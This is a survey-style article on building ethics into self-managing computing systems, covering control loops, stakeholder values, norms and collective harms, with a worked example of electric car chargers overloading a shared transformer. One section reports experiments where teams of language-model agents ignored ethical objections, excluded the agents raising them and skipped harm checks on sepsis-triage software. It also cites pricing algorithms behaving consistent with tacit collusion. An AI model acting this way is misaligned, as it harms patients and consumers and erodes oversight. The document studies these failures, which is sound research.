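# Engineering ethics into self-managing computing systems at the scale of society

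## Self-managing computing systems and the people they affect

A self-managing computing system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its behaviour without waiting for an operator. For example, a data centre may start extra servers when traffic rises. When many such systems act for different people and share the same roads, power lines or data, the outcome can be unfair or harmful even though each system does what its owner asked. Engineering ethics into these systems at the scale of society means designing for their combined effect. Engineers have to learn what the affected people value, choose a standard for treating them, and build software and rules that meet that standard. Most of the methods come from multiagent research, the branch of computer science that studies interacting software agents, and most of the evidence comes from simulation.

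### Autonomic computing

Self-managing computing got its present name, "autonomic computing", in March 2001, when Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, called for it in a keynote address at Harvard University. That October he set out the case in a manifesto, IBM's *autonomic computing*. His argument was largely about labour. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, written by more than 4,000 programmers. By some estimates the world would need over 200 million IT workers once a billion people and millions of businesses were online. Horn's precedent was the telephone network, where automatic switching in the 1920s let AT&T meet demand without running out of switchboard operators. He wanted computers to handle their own upkeep the way the autonomic nervous system adjusts heart rate and pupil size without conscious effort.

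Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, supplied the usual definition: computing systems that manage themselves according to high-level objectives from administrators. They described four aspects of self-management, which engineers now abbreviate, with others like them, as "self-*" properties:

- Self-configuration: a new component registers itself, and the rest of the system adjusts to its presence.
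- Self-optimisation: the system keeps tuning its own parameters, of which a large database may have hundreds.
- Self-healing: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults.
- Self-protection: the system defends itself against attacks and against failures that spread from one part to the next.

Kephart and Chess's running example is an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five software modules. Within minutes its tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and its knowledge of how the modules depend on each other to identify the one module at fault, and sends a report to a human developer. People are still involved, but they come in later and do less. Kephart and Chess expected this shift to be gradual, with software first collecting information, later suggesting actions, and eventually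 making the lower-level decisions itself.

The term "self-managing" has never had a precise definition. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, use "autonomic", "self-managing" and "self-adaptive" interchangeably. They also report a growing tendency to reserve "autonomic" for systems with more than one of the four properties, and for systems that respond to present conditions. A database would qualify if it changed its plan for answering a query while the query was running, but not if it only computed the plan beforehand.

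### The control loop and the objective

A thermostat works like a very simple self-managing system. It measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the furnace on or off. IBM extended this scheme into a reference model for self-managing computing systems called the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge). In this model, software called the autonomic manager controls a "managed element", which can be anything from a printer to a whole network.

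Suppose the managed element is a group of web servers and the target is a response within two seconds.

1. Monitor: sensors report response times, processor load and memory use to the manager.
2. Analyse: the manager compares the readings with the target, finds that most responses now take longer than two seconds, and looks for the cause, such as a rush of visitors or a failing disk.
3. Plan: it chooses a remedy, say two more servers, and may first try the change on its internal model of the system to see whether anything else would break.
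4. Execute: effectors, the parts that carry out changes, start the servers.

All four steps draw on a store called knowledge, which holds the target, the model of the system, and what the manager has learned about the system's state. The next round of readings shows whether the remedy worked. Delay is a weakness of this arrangement. If the readings arrive late, the manager may add servers for a rush that is already over.

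Huebscher and McCann distinguish three ways for an administrator to express the target, and the choice makes a large difference. The most direct is a rule that links an event and a condition to an action, such as adding servers when 95 per cent of response times exceed two seconds and spare machines exist. Rules are easy to write, but they can conflict, as when the web servers and the application servers behind them both need the last spare machine. Some conflicts appear only while the system is running.

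An administrator who sets a goal specifies the desired result and leaves the means to the manager. For example, the goal might be that web servers answer within two seconds and application servers within one. But a goal only classifies states as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose machines are short and the manager can reach only two states, one with web and application response times of 2.1 and 1.1 seconds and the other with 1.9 and 6 seconds. Both miss the goal, so it gives the manager no reason to pick the first, although most administrators surely would.

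A utility function closes that gap by giving each state a number. Written as U(*w*, *a*), where *w* and *a* are the two response times, it lets the manager choose the best state within reach even when no state is good. But someone must put a number on everything that matters to the decision, which Huebscher and McCann call extremely hard. It is hard even for response times, and harder for privacy and safety, which have no unit of measurement.

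Kephart and Chess argued that self-management would reduce human error in daily operation but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in the goals themselves. Such errors would also be difficult to trace, because a high-level policy affects behaviour only indirectly. Kephart and Chess wanted better tools for stating goals, and systems that behave reasonably when given bad ones. If necessary, these systems would fall back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior", but they did not specify whose notions these would be.

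They also assumed that whoever runs the system sets its goals. For example, one of Horn's sample instructions for a business is to watch competitors and, if they are winning in some market, adjust prices and the supply chain. The owner alone writes that instruction, but the result also affects shoppers and suppliers, and the MAPE-K loop makes no provision for them.

### From machine ethics to sociotechnical systems

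Meanwhile, the separate field of machine ethics had taken up the question of how to make a machine's own decisions ethically acceptable. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) say the field is concerned with how machines behave toward human users and perhaps other machines, which sets it apart from the older study of how people ought to use computers.

The philosopher James Moor, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), distinguishes ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them, from implicit ethical agents, which have safety or security built in, like a cash machine that limits daily withdrawals. He ranks two other kinds above these. Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to varied situations and resolve conflicts between those principles. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also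 have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor's levels grade one agent at a time. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, shifted the focus to the arrangement in which agents operate, and proposed that its norms give agents a working basis for their decisions. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, developed a fuller model that much of the later work builds on. In their view, ethics always involves several parties because it combines one party's concern for another with some notion of justice. They add that an agent can faithfully carry out an unethical instruction. Their unit of analysis is therefore the sociotechnical system, which includes people and organisations, the software that acts for them, and the resources they share.

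The model sorts the parties by what they can do:

| Term | Meaning | In a hospital's patient transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Anyone with an interest in how the system is specified or run | Patients, nurses, doctors, the hospital |
| Principal | A stakeholder who acts in the system and can choose what to do | The nurse and the physician |
| Agent | Software that decides and acts on a principal's behalf | For instance, a program that requests a bed for the nurse |
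| Resource | Data, services and devices that the agents use | For instance, the patient records |

A running system has a social tier, made up of principals, and a technical tier, made up of agents and resources. The system exists in the interactions among these three, with no separate program above them, and each agent has its own representation of the whole.

Patients have an obvious interest in when and where the hospital moves them, but they generally make none of the decisions, so Murukannaiah and colleagues count them as stakeholders but not as principals. A designer who consulted only the people who operate the transfer software would hear from nurses and doctors but not from patients. In the model, engineers therefore start by asking all stakeholders about their goals and value preferences. They turn the answers into a specification that covers both what the agents are technically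 able to do and the roles and expectations that bind the principals.

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, treat an agent and its human principal as a pair in which the agent supplies the automation and the principal is accountable. They hold that the more autonomous the agent is, the more accountable its principal is.

### Values, norms, sanctions and postures

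A *value* is something people treat as worth pursuing across many situations. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a framework for personal agents that take other people's values into account, draws on two psychologists' accounts of values. Shalom Schwartz describes values as broad motivational goals such as security, achievement and benevolence. Milton Rokeach distinguishes terminal values, which are end states such as freedom, from instrumental values, which are ways of behaving that lead to those end states.

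People largely share the same values but rank them differently. A *value preference* ranks one value above another in a given context. *Elessar* uses the running example of Frank, a student whose phone agent decides who may see his location. At a mathematics olympiad, he prefers the pleasure of sharing his location to keeping it private, which the framework records as (pleasure ≻ privacy, olympiad), where ≻ means "ranks above". The record includes the context because a change of context can reverse the order. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe Charlie, who is visually impaired and puts safety before privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. When a trusted friend travels with him, the agent doesn't need to give up his privacy. Even four values make six pairs, which over ten contexts gives sixty rankings for one person.

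A *norm* is an expectation that one party may hold another to. Frank is committed to telling his mother, Grace, where he is whenever he is away from home. His uncle Harold forbids him to make Harold's location public. A party can break a norm, unlike the cash machine's withdrawal limit, but may have to answer for doing so. Breaking a norm is sometimes the right choice, for example when two norms conflict. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues say that actors may deviate from norms if they can justify what they did.

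A *sanction* is a positive or negative reaction to someone's keeping or breaking a norm. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe an agent that decides how loudly a phone should ring. If its specification always puts safety above privacy, it will ring aloud for a family member's call, even for a user who spends the week in meetings. It will break the norms of the people nearby more often than an agent that weighs the two values by context, and their agents will sanction it more. The agent can also learn from these sanctions what others value.

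An action can comply with every norm and still be unfair. In *Elessar*, an action that complies with the norms counts as legitimate, which is a weaker standard than just. Murukannaiah and colleagues fill this gap with the concept of ethical posture, which they define at two levels.

An *individual ethical posture* is how an agent responds to the value preferences of others affected by its actions. When Frank meets Harold in Times Square, an agent that considers only Frank's pleasure could publicly announce that both men are there, while one that also considers Harold's privacy tells only Grace. Another posture is based on inequity aversion, a concept from economics. The agent keeps a running account of "guilt" for acting against other people's preferences, and it treats the guilt it expects from a doubtful action as a reason not to take it.

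A *systemic ethical posture* is the standard for how a whole system treats its stakeholders. Murukannaiah and colleagues name two candidates: utilitarianism, which maximizes total welfare regardless of how it is distributed, and egalitarianism, which minimizes disparity in how far people get what they prefer. A location service that delights most of its users but exposes a few could meet the utilitarian standard and fail the egalitarian one. The people who join a system may also hold a different posture from the one its designers built into it.

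### The 2020 tutorial

The builders of self-managing systems were already familiar with agents. Kephart and Chess had described autonomic systems as multiagent systems, and Huebscher and McCann recall critics who dismissed the early work as multiagent research under a new name. In *Autonomic computing with self-governed super-agents*, Stathis objected that most of the original work, including the MAPE-K loop, had concentrated on self-management and neglected self-governance. He used self-governance to mean setting and revising top-level goals and regulations, and judging whether behaviour complies with them.

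The ethical programme reached this community through a tutorial at its 2020 conference on autonomic computing and self-organising systems. In the abstract of *Ethics in Self-\* Sociotechnical Systems*, Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh (2020) argued that multiagent research could help make autonomic systems ethical "not just at a single-agent level but at a societal level". They promised to teach how to describe a decentralised system together with the postures of its agents and of the whole (specification), how an agent can select actions that fit the postures of everyone concerned (reasoning), and how to draw out stakeholders' value preferences through negotiation over what the system should be (elicitation).

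These methods were not equally mature. The outline that Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and Singh posted for the session lists specification, reasoning and negotiation as techniques, but verification, simulation and elicitation (learning people's values from surveys or behaviour) as research directions. Three years later, *Ethics in MAS* (2023), a two-hour version by the same presenters, still scheduled three minutes each for verification and elicitation, compared with fifteen for reasoning.

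## Deciding whether the society needs designing as well as each system

Engineers usually test a self-managing system by itself, feeding it readings and checking that it responds as its owner would want. Such a test can't reveal harm that depends on what other systems are doing at the same time. This kind of harm doesn't arise everywhere, and coordinating systems with different owners costs money and limits the owners' freedom, so engineers need to know when coordination is worthwhile.

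### Four chargers on one street

Four homes on a street each have an electric car and a self-managing charger that draws 7 kW. One transformer, the device that steps the voltage down for household use, serves all four homes and can carry 14 kW of charging. Electricity is cheap for three hours each night, so the transformer can deliver 14 × 3 = 42 kWh of charging in that time. The homes need 21, 21, 14 and 7 kWh, or 63 kWh in all.

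Each charger reads the tariff, works out how long its car needs to charge and picks the cheap hours. Each choice is correct on its own, and even a car that needs 21 kWh would be full when the cheap period ends. But the four chargers start together and draw 28 kW, twice what the transformer can carry.

Suppose the electricity company now installs a limiter that admits chargers first come, first served. If the two cars that need 21 kWh each plug in first, they take both places for the full three hours. The other two cars get nothing, although one of them needed only an hour. The transformer is safe and no charger has malfunctioned. Other rules would divide the 42 kWh differently. Choosing a rule is a question of fairness that no charger can settle alone, because none has data on the neighbours' needs.

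A society of self-managing systems can go wrong in four ways, and each calls for a different check. Harm may arise only from the systems' combined actions. Their control loops may react to one another. Their behaviour may drift after approval. And responsibility may be spread over so many parties that nobody is accountable for the result.

### Harm that exists only in the sum

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, measured the street's problem with real drivers in Alberta, Canada. In July 2023 they randomly divided 202 electric cars into three groups. Owners of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home in off-peak hours (10 pm to 6 am and 10 am to 2 pm). Owners of another 70 earned the same rate for all their home charging but let software schedule it. Owners of the other 62 charged as before. The area still had too few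 electric cars to overload real transformers, so the researchers sorted each group into "virtual transformers" of about ten cars, added typical household demand, and calculated how far the total would exceed a realistic capacity.

The off-peak reward worked as intended for each car. Drivers moved their charging out of the evening, and overloads in peak hours fell by about 70 per cent. But overloads in off-peak hours rose by 133 per cent, because so many cars began charging when the reward began. Compared with the control group, the average maximum demand on a ten-car transformer was 24 per cent higher with the reward and 17 per cent lower when software made the cars take turns. Neighbours on a real street probably behave more alike than randomly grouped drivers. When Bailey and colleagues regrouped the cars by similarity, overloads became more frequent, but the reward increased them by about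 as much as before.

They explain the result with a rule for sizing transformers that Boiteux and Stasi published in 1964:

q_T = Σᵢ (q̄ᵢ + λKᵢσᵢ)

Here q_T is the capacity the transformer needs, q̄ᵢ is the average peak demand of home *i*, and σᵢ is how irregular that demand is. Kᵢ is how closely the home's surges coincide with those of the group, and λ is a safety margin. An engineer can estimate q̄ and σ from one home, but can't measure K by testing a single charger, because K describes a home's relation to the others. K rises when homes share a cheap period.

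A price that reacts to demand can prevent much of this harm. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of price-driven charging, nearly all of which found new peaks. But 34 of the 38 simulations held the wholesale price fixed no matter how many cars charged. In reality, a national fleet that charges in the cheapest hour makes that hour more expensive, and some of the cars move to other hours. Hirth used German data for 2025 to simulate 100 households on one local grid, half of which had a car that charged according to price. After an adjustment for the extra electricity the cars use, the peak rose by 260 per cent with fixed prices and only 5 per cent with prices that responded to demand.

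Hirth's result is a good reason not to expect that systems sharing a signal will always cause trouble, but it would not help the street. Four homes can't move a national price, and Hirth found that peaks return where car ownership is above the national average. The Alberta reward was also a fixed amount paid at fixed hours, so this feedback could not change it.

### Control loops that react to one another

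The four chargers don't monitor each other, but programs that set prices monitor their rivals' prices, which other programs may have changed minutes earlier. In terms of the MAPE-K loop, each program monitors the price changes that others execute.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied this at German filling stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Germany makes fuel prices public, which gave the researchers their data and gives the programs their competitors' prices. Stations don't announce that they have bought the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones had. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article of the same title. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals' prices, how it responded to crude oil prices,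 and how it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their profits. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, and used that prediction to estimate the effect. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but stations with no local rival gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had.

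The price data suggest how this happened. In markets where all the stations had adopted pricing programs, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that cuts its price therefore wins few extra customers before the others match it, so it has little reason to cut. Each program does what its owner bought it to do, and motorists pay more. An auditor who tested the program at one station of a pair while the other still set prices by hand would have seen no rise in margins.

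Since adoption is inferred, some stations may be misclassified. Clark and Ershov also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms, and they can't tell whether rivals had bought the same software. But the petrol study isn't the only evidence. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on pricing by language models, calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "now substantial" and also cites repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

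### Behaviour that drifts after approval

Suppose an inspector approves the street when only two of its homes have electric cars. Two chargers draw 14 kW, which the transformer can carry. Two more households then buy cars and chargers of the same approved model, and the transformer overloads although nobody has changed the software.

The behaviour of systems that learn can drift even when their number stays the same. If places go to the first comers, a learning charger might learn to start a few minutes before the cheap period. If the neighbours' chargers learn this too, they will start earlier and earlier, and all of them will end up buying expensive electricity to hold a place. The petrol software also keeps learning. According to Clark and Ershov, it trains on past data and then on the results of its own prices, and its developers report that most buyers let it run without human intervention.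 A test on the day of installation therefore covers a different pricing strategy from the one in use a year later.

People's values and the law change as well. In *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024) discuss a robot that helps a hospital emergency department decide which patients to see first. They propose that a neutral auditor, in this case an ethics committee, keep examining the results after the robot is in service, but they report no trial of this design.

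### Responsibility spread over many parties

In the morning, the owners of the two uncharged cars complain. Their neighbours followed the tariff, the manufacturer can show that its chargers find the cheap hours, and the electricity company can show that the transformer stayed within its limit. These defences are all valid, and although a court might hold one of the parties liable, nobody had agreed to make sure that the street's cars could be driven.

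Singh, in *Autonomous Agents and Ethical Multiagent Systems*, traces this kind of gap to the way engineers write requirements. His example, "X will arrive before Y", constrains the system as a whole but makes no one accountable. If X commits to Z to arrive early, Z can ask X for an explanation when that fails. Alternatively, Y could commit to arriving late, or a fourth party could commit to persuading one of them. The order of arrival is the same in each case, but a different party is accountable for it. "The chargers will together stay below 14 kW" also constrains the whole system without making anyone accountable.

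*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in teams of AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers set 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics, and gave each one to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served the business goals better but scored worse on ethics. Human raters, who didn't know whether a single agent or an organisation had written each consulting proposal, scored the proposals' ethics at 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations on a scale from 0 to 1. Managing agents had split the work into narrow subtasks, and the agents doing those subtasks tended to leave ethics out. When some agents emailed objections, others ignored them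 and then dropped the objectors from later emails.

The gap varies with the model. Shen and colleagues found that it nearly closed in two of three settings with the newer Opus 4.5. It was mostly absent in two OpenAI models, though one of those scored low on ethics even when working alone. The gap reappeared with some later models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) reused the task of writing software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers. The share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was lower than the single agent's by 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 35 points with Opus 4.6 and about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

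Agents in teams were less likely to check the assembled software for harm, and when they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it or treat dealing with it as another agent's job. Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. What worked best was a written safety specification for the whole system, plus one agent with the authority to change any agent's work to meet it. All the agents in these experiments served one client, so the results are relevant to how responsibility gets lost, but not to conflicts between owners.

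### Ethics in the small and in the large

Much of the writing on machine ethics concerns a single agent facing a terrible choice. The standard case is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it and kills one. Self-driving cars have renewed interest in it. Chopra and Singh call the study of individual agents' decisions "ethics in the small" and argue that dilemmas make poor research questions because every option is bad by construction. Moral philosophy has produced several useful principles, such as utilitarianism and egalitarianism, but they are incompatible with one another. A maxim such as "cause no harm to humans" doesn't help much either, because no agent can compute all the consequences of an action.

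Some researchers propose asking the public instead. Chopra and Singh dismiss opinion surveys about dilemmas as "little more than parlor games". Murukannaiah and colleagues also give a reason for doubt, citing work by Bostyn and colleagues in which people's answers to hypothetical trolley questions did not predict what the same people did in real life.

Chopra and Singh would rather examine the society that produces the dilemma. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, and so is letting them starve. Chopra and Singh fault the society that left him no decent option, without judging Valjean himself. They also point out that driving schools drill ordinary norms, such as not using a phone at the wheel, rather than teaching grand dilemmas.

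Chopra and Singh judge a society by its outcomes. They pick a set of values, *V*, and count a sociotechnical system as ethical at a given moment if its outcomes at that moment fit *V*. A system can therefore be ethical today and lapse later. Norms are a means to good outcomes, but following them doesn't guarantee those outcomes. Chopra and Singh adapt an example of a lender whose algorithm ignores race but still rejects worthy black applicants. The regulator calls the lender to account, finds that it broke no rule and was not negligent, and clears it. An inquiry into the lender's conduct would end there, but Chopra and Singh would have the regulator go on to change the norms, for instance by closing the loophole and making lenders report their outcomes every quarter.

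This argument is persuasive about where to look, but it leaves much of the decision open. Since *V* can be anybody's values, the street may be ethical from the electricity company's viewpoint, because the transformer survives, and unethical from the viewpoint of owners whose car batteries are empty. Chopra and Singh accept this consequence. Better norms also can't remove every hard choice. The homes need 63 kWh and the cheap period supplies only 42, so under any rule somebody gets less electricity than they need or pays more for it.

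### Whether considerate agents would be enough

An obvious reply is that the chargers cause problems only because each one serves its owner alone. On this view, if each charger gave proper weight to the neighbours' needs, good results would follow without any design for the street. The reply matters more now that AI agents increasingly make choices on people's behalf.

Suppose four chargers are all designed to give way to their neighbours in the same way. Each predicts that the others will need the first cheap hours, so it waits for the last one. All four then start together. The limiter admits two, which receive 7 kWh each, and 28 of the 42 kWh go unused. Designing each charger to give way doesn't enable it to predict which of several equally considerate plans its neighbours are following.

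*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports something close to this. In a simulation, 50 AI agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A trip on a road that *n* of the *N* agents chose took 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. The instructions told every agent to consider how others might react to the same information. When the agents also received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes when the tip came with a one-sentence warning that many drivers would probably follow it and crowd that road. About 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush to the other one that did not happen, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

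These agents anticipated other drivers' choices but were not told to care about those drivers' interests. Caring would probably not have helped, because an agent that expects a rush to the other road already spares people by staying off it. Giving agents different information did help. In groups of 20, trips took 95 minutes when all the agents received the warning, 71 when none did, and 65 when only five did and the rest saw the previous day's travel times. The extreme result depends on the model, as two other model families moved in the same direction without settling on one road.

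Groups of only humans stayed near an even split between the roads. When 5 humans shared the roads with 15 agents, the humans increasingly took the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If each agent had been driving for a person, the people with agents would have been worse off than those without.

Accurate information doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had 16 agents each try to get one job done on either of two servers, A and B. At one point nine jobs remained, A could complete six and B two. If *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the number of completed jobs was

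C(*m*, *b*) = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Nine agents each sent a request to A or B. They all received the same correct evidence that A, which had been out of service, was working again. In all 24 runs with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 that combined this evidence with an explanation of how A could recover, all nine agents chose A, completing six jobs and leaving B idle. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. Even a purely selfish agent should have chosen B, where it was certain to succeed, over A, where its chance was 6 in 9. The researchers then gave the agents numbers without instructions for using them. In two of the models, groups whose members had different numbers spread their requests better and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number.

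Making individual agents more capable does not reliably fix problems that arise when they work together. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear tendency for the gap between teams and single agents to shrink as models improved. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments with seven small language models competing for a limited resource.

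The reply also assumes that owners want considerate agents. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me the Money! A Field Experiment on Electric Vehicle Charge Timing*, found that payment cut drivers' peak-hour charging by 49 per cent, while an appeal to the common good had no discernible effect.

Small changes across a whole system can achieve what individual planning does not. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe an experiment that Google, their employer, ran with its Maps app in ten large US cities. On alternating days over six months, the app steered drivers away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city, onto routes that took about as long. This changed the recommended route for under 2 per cent of trips. Speeds rose modestly, by about 2 per cent on the targeted segments and 0.35 per cent on all affected roads, gains that planning each trip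 separately had missed.

### Signs that the society needs designing

An engineer can look for most of the trouble before building anything:

- Multiply the most that one system can draw by the number of systems, and compare the result with what they share. On the street, 4 × 7 = 28 kW against 14 kW.
- Look for anything that would make the systems act at the same moment, such as a common tariff, a broadcast warning or the same underlying model.
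- Repeat the test at several levels of adoption. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated Florence, Milan and Rome. In heavy traffic, navigation services reduced carbon emissions while few drivers used them, but the benefit weakened, vanished or reversed as more drivers did.
- Check whether any system's readings include what another system has just done. If they do, test the systems together, including the case in which every competitor has one.
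- List what could change without triggering a new approval: the number of systems, what they have learned, the law, or what people want.
- Take the worst plausible outcome and name the person who would have to explain it. If everyone involved could answer by showing that their own system worked correctly, nobody is accountable for the whole.

Engineers have to weigh a positive result against the drawbacks of coordination. In Alberta, 20 of the 70 cars with managed charging left the experiment, compared with 9 of the 70 with the off-peak reward, although 9 of those 20 left because of password faults. Drivers who stayed overrode the schedule in only 44 of 5,743 sessions. If the street had a transformer that could carry 28 kW of charging, all four cars could charge fully in the cheap hours, and the engineers could concentrate on making each charger work well.

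## Finding out who is affected and what they value

Once an engineer knows that the street needs a common charging rule, they have to find out what the rule should protect. Someone must first decide whom to ask, because the car owners and the electricity company may not be the only people with something at stake. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the search for people's values into three steps: identifying which values are relevant in a setting, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the individual rankings into one for the society.

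### Listing the stakeholders

Users are easier to identify than other stakeholders because they have accounts or devices. For the phone-ringing agent mentioned earlier, Murukannaiah and colleagues count as stakeholders the caller, the person called, everyone within earshot, and a library that wants its reading room quiet. On the street, a lodger without a car depends on the same transformer as the car owners. If one owner is a district nurse, her patients have an interest in whether her car starts in the morning.

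*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a drone monitors the environment and adjusts its own flight path and sensors. Its operator, the regulator and the conservation agencies are easy to identify and can state their wishes. The residents below may never learn who is flying it. Wildlife can't be consulted, so somebody has to represent its interests.

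### General and context-specific values

The quickest way to get a list of values is to use an existing one. Schwartz's list has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Rokeach's list is a common alternative. Such lists are meant to apply across cultures and situations, but experts wrote them without involving the stakeholders, and Liscio and colleagues consider them too generic for practical use. For example, knowing that a resident ranks universalism above power doesn't help much in deciding where to put a wind turbine.

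Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *Axies*, propose looking for context-specific values, which apply to one setting and are defined for it. On social media, for example, privacy matters but physical health probably doesn't, and privacy means control over who collects and spreads one's information. In their method, also called Axies, a few people read what stakeholders have written and infer the values behind it.

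Each annotator first works alone. Nobody can read tens of thousands of opinions, so software chooses the order. It represents each opinion as a list of 768 numbers, arranged so that similar sentences lie close together, and picks the opinion least like anything that has come up so far:

o_next = argmaxₒ minₓ d(o, x)

Here *x* stands for each opinion already shown to the group and each value this annotator has already noted, and *d* is the distance between two items. Annotators stop when several new opinions in a row add nothing to their lists. They then meet and compare the values on their combined list two at a time, starting with the most similar pair. They can merge the two values, reword them or leave them as they are. Finally, they write a "defining goal" for each value. The goal for "economic prosperity" during the Covid pandemic was being able to pay for what you need.

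Six annotators in two groups tried this on opinions from two Dutch consultations held in spring 2020, one about lifting Covid restrictions (59,461 opinions) and one about energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân (3,221 opinions). Reading took each annotator a little over an hour per topic, and merging took each group about two hours. The lists of values for energy policy included landscape preservation, energy independence and distrust of big players, none of which is on Schwartz's list.

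*What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) compared these lists with Schwartz's. Two evaluators with policy training, who didn't know which list each value came from, rated how useful citizens' preferences about that value would be to a policy maker. The values found for a topic scored clearly higher on that topic than Schwartz's did, and the gap was wider for energy than for Covid, which touched most parts of life. Another 72 people, recruited online, labelled opinions with values from one of the lists. They used the context-specific values more often and agreed with each other more about them, although agreement was low for every list. They found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values. The two groups of annotators also produced different lists for the same topic. For instance, one group listed "fairness" where the other listed "equal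 opportunities" and "regional benefits".

The specific lists therefore look more useful, but only two people rated their usefulness, and the annotators were all highly educated and between 20 and 35. The stakeholders contributed only the opinions they had written. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a way to involve them more. Participants choose and rank values for each situation, once for themselves and once as they think their community would. A language model then assigns each chosen value to the nearest of Schwartz's ten. This lets people use their own terms and keeps the general list as a common scale for comparing situations.

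### What people say and what they do

Murukannaiah and colleagues expect that sending a questionnaire to everyone on the list would be futile. Their main evidence is an experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018). Students answered ten trolley-style questions online, and a week or two later 192 of them came one at a time to a laboratory with an electroshock machine connected to two cages. The experimenter told them that in 20 seconds five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. (No mouse received a shock.) A student's earlier answers did not predict whether they pressed the button. Another 83 students only imagined the scene, and they were twice as likely not to press the button as those who faced it.

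Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that this was not the first such comparison, and noted that Bostyn et al. had changed the victims to mice and the harm to a shock. The difference between imagining and acting is a better explanation than the possibility that people's views on sacrificing humans don't carry over to mice. Among the students who only imagined the mice, the ten answers were linked to the choice, and Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculated that the laboratory experiment had at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting a link that strong.

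None of this condemns every questionnaire. Asking someone who may see their location is a long way from asking whom they would let a tram kill, and "futile" is stronger than the evidence. But a second difficulty affects even mundane questions. Charlie, the visually impaired traveller whose agent sends friends photographs of his surroundings, reverses his ranking when his trusted friend Dave is with him:

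(safety ≻ privacy, travelling alone)

(privacy ≻ safety, travelling with Dave)

In a survey, Charlie has to give one answer about which of the two matters more to him, and an agent that relies on that answer will be wrong on some of his journeys.

### Learning from conduct

Murukannaiah and colleagues would have the agent learn from real situations instead, using three kinds of evidence. In Charlie's case, they might look like this:

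- His own actions: he puts the camera away whenever Dave joins him.
- His reaction to the agent: he deletes a picture it has sent, or thanks it for one.
- Sanctions from others: a passer-by's agent complains about being photographed.

Each of these can be interpreted in more than one way. Charlie may have put the camera away because its battery was low. Moral psychologists face the same problem. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on trolley dilemmas, objects to labelling every choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", because researchers who do this assume the reasoning they were supposed to discover.

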